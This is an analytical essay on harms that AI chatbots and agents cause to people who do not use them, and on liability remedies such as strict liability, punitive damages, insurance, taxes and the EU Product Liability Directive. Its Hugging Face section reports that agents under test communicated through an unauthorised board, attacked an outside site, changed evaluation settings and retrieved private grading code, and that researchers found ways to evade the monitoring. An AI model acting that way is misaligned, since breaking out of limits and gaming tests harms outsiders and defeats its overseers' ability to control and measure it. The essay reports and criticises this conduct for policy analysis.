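In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photos the women had posted. Grok published the results as public replies.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group based both estimates on a random sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million. Sampling error for the 3 million figure is only about 1%. The figure for children is less precise because it is based on about 100 images in the sample, and chance alone could put it between about 19,000 and 28,000.

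The definition matters more than the sampling, because the group counted pictures of people in swimwear and did not separate edited photos of real people from pictures of invented ones. The New York Times looked only at sexualised images of women and estimated at least 1.8 million in nine days, or about 200,000 a day, compared with about 270,000 a day in the broader estimate. The two estimates are close enough to show that Grok made sexualised images in very large numbers. Neither shows how many real people were in them, since one woman could appear in a single image or in hundreds.

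The framework xAI published in August 2025 set its threshold at mass deaths or vast damage, which bikini pictures could not meet, however many there were. The company's usage policy did forbid pornographic images of real people, but that same month The Verge reported that Grok's "spicy" video mode had produced topless clips of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. After that report, the events of December should not have surprised xAI.

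Within weeks, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and X warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded such content. Punishing those users is fair, but one company ran both the image generator and the network that displayed the results, so it could also have blocked the requests.

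X first limited image generation on its network to paying subscribers, then announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters tested Grok on photos of themselves and one another, and still obtained sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month.

### False statements about named people

In May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. The summary falsely claimed that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the group. Walters had nothing to do with the case. Riehl doubted the claim, quickly found that it was false and never published it.

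Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025. OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong and had worked to reduce such errors. The one person known to have read ChatGPT's claim about Walters had not believed it, and Walters could not show that it had harmed him.

The outcome depended heavily on Riehl. A busy recruiter might have believed a similar claim about a job candidate. The recruiter would have seen the same warning as Riehl, but the person the claim is about never sees it and can't make anyone heed it. A developer that relies on warnings therefore needs to know how often users act on them.

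In another case, Meta's chatbot falsely stated that the American activist Robby Starbuck had taken part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. He found out when someone posted a screenshot. He told Meta, then sued in April 2025, alleging that the false statements had continued. Meta settled in August, and Starbuck agreed to advise it on political bias in AI. This arrangement may help some other people, but few of them are well known enough to learn about a chatbot's false statements from a stranger's screenshot.

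### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. An investigation by METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They mostly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI also disclosed that on 19 July five agents had run commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

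An assessment of one agent might not have predicted this. Zhao and colleagues found that agents working together can fail together far more often than separate tests suggest.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR and another research group later tested the company's monitoring and found several ways an agent could avoid it. They also found that OpenAI had not been monitoring reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI now monitors all such training, and all evaluations, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

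California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Eight other states had sued in October, mostly over statements that ChatGPT was safe. Bernard and Hendrix report that those suits also cite the break-in and that Iowa's includes a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of agents.

Hugging Face was harmed by a test meant to find out how dangerous the agents were, before the public could use them. Testing can therefore expose outsiders to harm, and the decision to run a test needs its own list of who could be hurt. Developers have good reason to run such tests, because skipping them would leave everyone exposed to unmeasured dangers, but that doesn't justify every way of running them. As with Uber's test car in Tempe, a test should be compared with a more careful version of the same test. OpenAI now monitors more closely, which shows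 that closer monitoring is possible.

### What fell below the bar, and what was foreseeable

None of these harms came close to the severity thresholds in OpenAI's and xAI's frameworks. Tumbler Ridge, the deadliest case, left eight people dead and about two dozen injured. That total of roughly 32 is below California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, even if every injury was serious. The Hugging Face break-in is different because hacking is one of the dangers OpenAI's framework tracks. It did little harm, but it showed that much greater harm was possible by the same route.

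Developers could have foreseen most of these harms in general terms. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before Adams died, xAI had seen Grok undress a celebrity, and OpenAI warned its own users about false statements. In the Florida case, OpenAI answered that it could not have known what the gunman planned. That may be a good answer to the charge that it should have stopped him, but it matters much less to the release decision, where a developer only has to ask whether some users will try to plan attacks and how the model will respond.

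These harms look easier to anticipate in hindsight than they were, because people warn developers about hundreds of possible harms and a list of cases includes only the ones that happened. A better test of a developer's judgement is whether a precaution's expected benefits outweighed its drawbacks, given what the company knew at the time. Blocking requests to undress real people in images easily meets this test, because honest users lose almost nothing. It is much less clear whether reporting more accounts to the police does.

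### What a list of cases cannot show

Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* counts the Gates case as the tenth homicide that ChatGPT has been accused of abetting in less than two years, although Gates is alive and prosecutors dropped the charges. Before September's lawsuits, Bond's review for NPR had found more than 30 suits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users. Neither count measures how often such harm happens.

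Some people who kill will have used a popular chatbot, whether or not it influenced them. Suppose 500 million adults use one, and 1 in 50,000 of them would kill someone in a given year without it. Users would then commit 10,000 killings a year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised the risk by 1%, it would cause 100 more deaths, and if it lowered the risk by 1%, it would prevent 100. A list of ten known cases could look the same either way, because killings that a chatbot prevented don't lead to lawsuits.

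Luck also affects which cases are on the list. The Adams estate has its evidence because Soelberg posted videos of his chats, and Gates has his because he found a note. The families in Tumbler Ridge might never have heard of the ban if the press had not reported it. The developer holds the full records, which belong to the user's account, so the victim's family usually has to go to court for them. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that even British Columbia's government, which is suing OpenAI, could not get the chats.

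OpenAI argued that the Tumbler Ridge chats should stay sealed, citing Canadian privacy law and the police investigation. A US judge rejected this on 3 December and ordered the company to release most of them five days later, withholding passages about weapons and explosives, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The chats may show what ChatGPT wrote to one user, but not how it usually responds to people like her.

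Developers can estimate rates from their own data. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 of the 800 million people using it each week at the time. It did not estimate how many of them believed that a particular person was plotting against them, or how often ChatGPT agreed. Reviewers could count both in a random sample of the same conversations, which would help them estimate the danger to people like Adams far better than ten more lawsuits would.

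### Non-users whom the same systems help

The abilities behind these harms can also protect people. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans who each believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a version of GPT-4 that tried to change their minds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. People whom conspiracy theorists accuse and harass could benefit from this without using a chatbot themselves. But the researchers measured beliefs rather than harassment, and they had instructed the model to argue against the participants' beliefs. Soelberg was also much more deluded than a typical participant.

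An AI system's hacking ability can also help non-users. In July 2025, Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had helped find a flaw in SQLite, database software that runs on most smartphones. Attackers knew about the flaw and seemed about to use it, but it was fixed first. The fix protected people whose devices run SQLite, very few of whom had heard of Big Sleep.

This evidence is a good reason not to ban chatbots and agents over a list of terrible cases, but it doesn't excuse leaving out a safeguard that would keep the benefit. A chatbot that can talk people out of false beliefs doesn't also have to confirm them, and a developer can test which it does. Before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI could have given it hundreds of simulated conversations in which a user grows suspicious of a relative without good reason, then recorded how often its replies strengthened or weakened the suspicion.

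## Making developers bear the cost of harm to non-users

A developer pays for tests like these, but much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. If it skips the tests, much of the resulting harm is an externality, which means that it falls on others and the developer doesn't pay for it. A company that considers only its own profit will therefore tend to protect non-users too little, even if all its employees wish them well. Courts and lawmakers can change this by making the company pay for the harm.

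### The externality in numbers

Suppose a release would earn its developer $80 million and give users another $20 million in benefits beyond what they pay. The release would also do an expected $20 million of harm to users and $100 million to non-users. The developer would bear the full cost of the harm to users, who would demand refunds or leave, but would pay for only a tenth of the harm to non-users, because most of them would either never find out what hurt them or be unable to prove it.

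| $ million | Society | Developer today | Developer with tenfold damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Harm to users | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Harm to non-users | −100 | −10 | −100 |
| Net | −20 | +50 | −40 |

The developer goes ahead because it makes $50 million, even though the release leaves society $20 million worse off. If courts multiplied non-users' damages by ten, the developer would pay for the harm to everyone even though few non-users win their cases, and it would cancel the release.

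The developer might instead make the system safer. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would prevent 60% of the harm to non-users. Today it would save the developer only $6 million in damages, so the developer leaves it out. With tenfold damages, it would save $60 million. The developer would then make $10 million by releasing the safer system, and society would gain $30 million.

Full liability can also stop a good release. If the harm to non-users were $70 million, society would gain $10 million but the developer would lose $10 million, because it collects only $80 million of the $100 million in benefits. The law professor Weil answers this kind of worry in *Your AI Breaks It?* by pointing out that customers can pay for the liability through higher prices if the benefits exceed the risks. Higher prices work less well when the benefits go to people who pay nothing, such as patients helped by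 research done with the model. But a government could subsidise that research, which seems fairer than making injured people subsidise it.

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models the same problem for a company that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. A breach costs society (1 + e) times what it costs the company, where e is the ratio of the losses of customers, partners and other outsiders to the company's own loss. In the example above, the developer bears $30 million of the $120 million, so 1 + e is 4 and e is 3.

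Choi proves that the socially best level of deployment is never higher than the level the company chooses. With illustrative values for a financial company and an e of 1, the company picks a deployment level of 1.84 on the model's scale. A regulator who could set both deployment and security would pick 0.53, while one who could only limit deployment would pick 0.26, because the company would still spend too little on security. If the company had to pay for outsiders' losses as well as its own, it would choose 0.53 itself, which is an argument for liability over a simple limit on deployment.

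The proof shows the direction of the error but not its size, because nobody has measured e. It also covers companies that adopt AI, not developers that release it. And it leaves out benefits to non-users, so a company whose AI protected non-users more than it endangered them might deploy too little.

### Negligence and strict liability

| Remedy | When the developer pays | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
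| Negligence | A victim proves that it left out a reasonable precaution | Harm that remains after standard precautions |
| Strict liability | A victim proves that its system caused the harm | Harm that nobody can trace, or that exceeds its assets |
| Extra damages for uninsurable risk | A small accident reveals the danger of a much larger one | Disasters that come without warning |
| Compulsory insurance | Every year, through premiums | Risks that insurers misjudge or exclude |
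| Tax | Whenever it does the taxed activity | Harm that nobody can measure |
| No-fault fund | Whenever it contributes to the fund | Victims who don't know that AI was involved |

Negligence law makes a developer pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Weil compares this with driving. After a crash, courts consider whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or needed such a heavy car. A developer that ran all the standard tests will tend to escape liability when a criminal gets past its safeguards and runs a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

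Under strict liability, a person pays for the harm they cause, however careful they were. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and Weil wants them to apply it to the most advanced AI. A developer would then have a reason to delay releasing a system that no known precaution makes safe enough.

One objection is that the category is meant for uncommon activities, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. But very few companies build models that can break into well-defended networks. The case for strict liability is therefore much stronger for that ability than for help with cover letters.

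### Harm larger than the company can pay

Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets, and its model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million a year, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected cost is at most $20 million. A safeguard that costs $40 million a year and halves the risk would reduce expected harm by $100 million a year, but reduce the developer's expected cost by only $10 million. Strict liability alone doesn't solve this, because once damages exceed the developer's assets, further harm doesn't increase what it pays.

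Weil proposes that when a system does limited harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, its developer should pay punitive damages for the catastrophic risk as well as compensation for the actual harm. The break-in at Hugging Face would be an obvious candidate for such damages.

How well this works depends on how often such warnings come. Weil reasons that punitive damages can cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount if there are 1,000 warnings for every catastrophe, but only ten times that amount if there are ten. Suppose a developer and its insurers could pay up to $50 billion, and an attack killed a million people. At the earlier value of $13 million per death, the harm would be $13 trillion, so punitive damages could cover it only if there were at least 260 warnings for every such attack.

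American law restricts punitive damages too. The Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that they will rarely be constitutional at ten or more times the compensation. The tenfold damages in the opening example would just stay below that ratio, because the punitive part would be nine times the compensation. But if a break-in did $1 million of damage, $9 million in punitive damages would be tiny compared with the risk that the same agents could shut down hospitals. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for reprehensible conduct, so a careful developer of a dangerous system might never have to pay them.

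Compulsory insurance makes the developer pay before anything goes wrong. If the developer with $20 billion in assets had to buy $100 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about $100 million a year. The $40 million safeguard would cut the premium by $50 million, so the developer would adopt it, as long as the insurer could check that it worked.

A company whose insurer will pay for accidents has less reason to prevent them. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh this effect. Insurers can inspect a company, charge more for risky behaviour and refuse cover. But they have also underpriced risks to win business, and encouraged companies to comply superficially or hide information. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents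 that hurt people other than a company's customers, because customers already put some pressure on companies to keep them safe.

Trout recommends a narrow requirement for the largest developers to insure against catastrophes. Ideally, they would use a specialised insurer that they own together, and no developer could insure itself through a company that it alone owns. This seems sensible, since a shared insurer could learn from near misses at all its members. But the insurer would have no financial incentive to reduce losses beyond the limit of its cover. If it can lose at most $100 billion, it gains nothing from a precaution that reduces a $2 trillion disaster to a $200 billion one.

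### Harm nobody can trace

A job candidate who never learns that a screening tool reported a false conviction can't sue. A government can still charge the developer for the harm if it can estimate the total. In the earlier screening example, a tax of $1.20 per screening would add the candidates' expected loss to the tool's price without anyone having to identify the victims. The rate should fall when an audit finds fewer errors, because under a flat tax a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one.

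*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three purposes for taxing AI: discouraging harmful activity, sharing its costs and gains more fairly, and funding oversight. Funding oversight could matter a great deal to non-users, who need somebody to carry out the audits.

Taxes work best on things that are easy to measure. Faivre and Cen report that the utility AEP Ohio told households to expect their electricity bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Meters already record how much power a data centre uses, so a state could tax that use and spend the money on lowering residents' bills, though separating AI from other computing would be more difficult. False statements about people are harder to tax because no meter records them. Faivre and Cen also think that discrimination, loss of privacy and other violations of rights may be poor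 candidates for taxation altogether.

Tax revenue reaches victims only if a law directs it to them. One way to do this is a no-fault fund, which pays people who show that they suffered a certain kind of injury, without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. The United States has compensated people injured by vaccines this way since the 1980s, with money from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. A similar fund could pay victims of AI scams much faster than a lawsuit would. But victims would still have to show that the scammer used AI, which they may have no way of knowing. A fund also gives developers little reason to make their systems safer if they all pay the same rate.

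A fund can also become an excuse to limit liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made it easier for victims of American nuclear accidents to recover damages, but it also capped what the industry would owe. Weil argues that such a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate people. Capped liability does little to prevent the largest accidents, since the operator pays nothing for harm above the cap.

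Weil also accepts that some harms, such as election interference, arise through chains of causes too long and complex for any lawsuit to address. Those harms need ordinary regulation.

### When a user commits the crime

In many of the worst cases, a user harms the victim by misusing the developer's system. Courts have traditionally not held defendants liable for harm caused by someone else's deliberate crime, unless the defendant should have foreseen the crime or had a duty to guard against it.

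Courts can also divide responsibility, as the Miami jury did between Tesla and its driver. Because criminals often have no money, it matters whether the developer must cover their share. Suppose a shooting costs a family $2 million, and a jury finds the gunman 90% responsible and the developer 10%. If each owes only their own share, the family gets $200,000 from the developer and probably nothing from the gunman. If the developer must also cover what the gunman can't pay, the family gets the full $2 million.

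The developer can fairly object to paying for all the harm when it was only 10% responsible. Makers of kitchen knives don't pay for stabbings, and Congress gave gun makers broad protection from such claims in 2005. Weil replies that nobody knows how to make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers can build safeguards against misuse. This reply is strong for requests to undress strangers in photos, but weaker for questions about poisonous plants. A reasonable compromise would make the developer cover the criminal's unpaid share only if an affordable safeguard would probably have prevented the crime.

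### The law on bystanders

California's Supreme Court extended strict product liability to bystanders in *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.* (1969). Sandra Elmore was driving a nearly new car when it swerved across the road and hit Anna Waters's car. An expert testified that the drive shaft had come loose. The court ruled that a bystander injured by a defective product can recover damages from both the manufacturer and the retailer without proving that either was careless.

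The court added that bystanders should, if anything, have more protection than buyers when the injury was reasonably foreseeable, because a buyer can inspect a car and choose a reputable maker and dealer, while a bystander usually can do neither. This reasoning did not create an easier legal test or higher damages for bystanders. Arizona's courts followed it in *Caruth v. Mariani*.

The reasoning fits the job candidate's case very well, since the recruiter chose Astra and can check its work. But the rule probably wouldn't help her, because it covers personal injuries and she lost an interview. Suzanne Adams's family instead has to persuade a court that a chatbot is a product and that agreeing with a deluded user is a defect.

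The European Union has settled the first of those questions. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and gives a right to compensation to any natural person harmed by a defective one, including people who never bought or used it. Several of its rules address problems that non-users face:

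- Claimants must show a defect, damage and a causal link, but don't have to show carelessness.
- If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.
- A criminal's part in causing the damage doesn't reduce what the company owes the victim.

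The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Purely financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy aren't enough by themselves for a claim, so the directive could help an injured hospital patient but not the candidate. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made some other claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

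Two recent American statutes, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, leave enforcement to the state, so an injured person can't sue under them. Another California law, in force since January 2026, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation. A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 would make developers strictly liable to non-users for certain harms that the user neither intended nor could reasonably have anticipated.

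By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 consumer harm lawsuits (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). British Columbia's government has since sued too (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*), which shows that a public body can seek to recover costs that no single family would claim. But courts have decided little about what chatbot developers owe to non-users. The April ruling that let the suit over Soelberg's suicide continue was procedural. It did not resolve the claims of negligence and strict liability in that suit or in the one over his mother's death (Daily Journal, 2026, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*).

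*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected chatbot companies' attempts to rely on Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The companies still have other defences. In the suit over the shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360. The widow who brought the suit has also had to argue that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't shield the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The clearest American decision in favour of non-users is still the verdict against Tesla, and that case involved a car, which is plainly a product.

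The woman who sued OpenAI over her former boyfriend's harassment may have the strongest argument that a chatbot developer owed her a duty, because she says she had warned the company about him. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), her claims include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment, a rule that can apply to someone who lends a car to a driver they know is dangerous. In *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO 4.10.2026* (2026), she asked the judge to order OpenAI to tell her if the man tried to use ChatGPT again and to notify other potential victims named in his chats.

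There is some precedent for such a duty. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist who has reason to think a patient seriously endangers someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. A chatbot developer has no comparable relationship with most of its users, and its staff don't read most of their chats. The comparison is much closer once the developer's staff have reviewed a threat against a named person, or that person has complained. But the accused user has interests too. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that OpenAI raised the man's free speech rights at the hearing and that the judge apparently didn't discuss them before keeping his account suspended.

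### When paying becomes permission

Some critics object that charging developers for harm treats a wrong as something they can pay to do. Suppose a launch would earn $40 million and kill two pedestrians on average. A developer that pays the victims' relatives $13 million for each death keeps $14 million and may conclude that it has done nothing wrong, even though the victims themselves cannot be compensated.

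Fines can change how people see an obligation. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000 that when Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fines. But the fines were small, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of damages large enough to threaten a company.

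The best reply is that liability also deters. In the opening example, tenfold damages led the developer to add a safeguard that prevented 60% of the harm to non-users, and avoiding an injury is better for them than any payment afterwards. Abolishing liability would reduce the fee to zero without making the developer respect pedestrians more.

The objection is still a good reason not to rely on prices alone. A cap on each person's risk can rule out risks that would be unacceptable even if the developer paid for them, and liability can then cover the risk that remains. The objection is also a reason to keep negligence law alongside strict liability. A company can treat strict liability as a business expense, much like a tax, but a finding of negligence publicly establishes that the company failed the person it hurt.

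### Reporting harm, removing it and proving it

Liability does little for people who can't report the harm, stop it or prove it. Data protection law has produced one of the few complaint routes designed for non-users. In 2023, Italy's privacy regulator temporarily blocked ChatGPT, then required OpenAI to let people without accounts object to its use of their personal data and ask it to correct or erase false information. OpenAI set up an online form and offered erasure, but said correcting the errors was technically impossible at the time. Anthropic's usage policy gives an email address where people can report harmful or inaccurate outputs without an account.

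These routes help only if someone acts on the reports, which the woman in the harassment case alleges OpenAI failed to do. The EU's AI Act also lets anyone complain to a national authority about a suspected breach of the Act.

The Take It Down Act of 2025 is the strongest American law for getting images removed quickly. Since May 2026, social networks and similar platforms have had to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. The law covers nudity and explicit sexual acts, so it probably doesn't cover many of the pictures in which Grok put women in bikinis. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to accept reports of illegal content from anyone, but sets no fixed deadline for removal.

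Both laws are designed for content that somebody has posted. They are much less useful when a chatbot repeats a false accusation in private conversations, because there is no single page to take down. The developer has to stop the model from making the claim again, then test whether differently worded questions still produce it.

Victims who go to court for evidence may wait days or months. In the harassment case, the judge gave OpenAI four days to hand the man's chat logs to the woman's lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government. A judge ordered the release of most of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats almost ten months after the shooting. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that the judge rejected OpenAI's claim that a federal communications privacy law applied to the accounts.

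Users have an interest in keeping their chats private, so a developer shouldn't send those chats to everyone who complains. But it can preserve the relevant records as soon as a serious complaint arrives, and let a court decide who may see them.

The job candidate has a simpler need: to see the false conviction before she loses the interview over it. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act already provides this for ordinary background checks. An employer that plans to reject an applicant because of a background report must first give the applicant a copy, and the agency that compiled the report must generally investigate a disputed entry within 30 days. It is unclear whether the act covers a shortlist written by an AI agent. Lawmakers could settle this by applying the same rule to any AI-written claim about an applicant's record.
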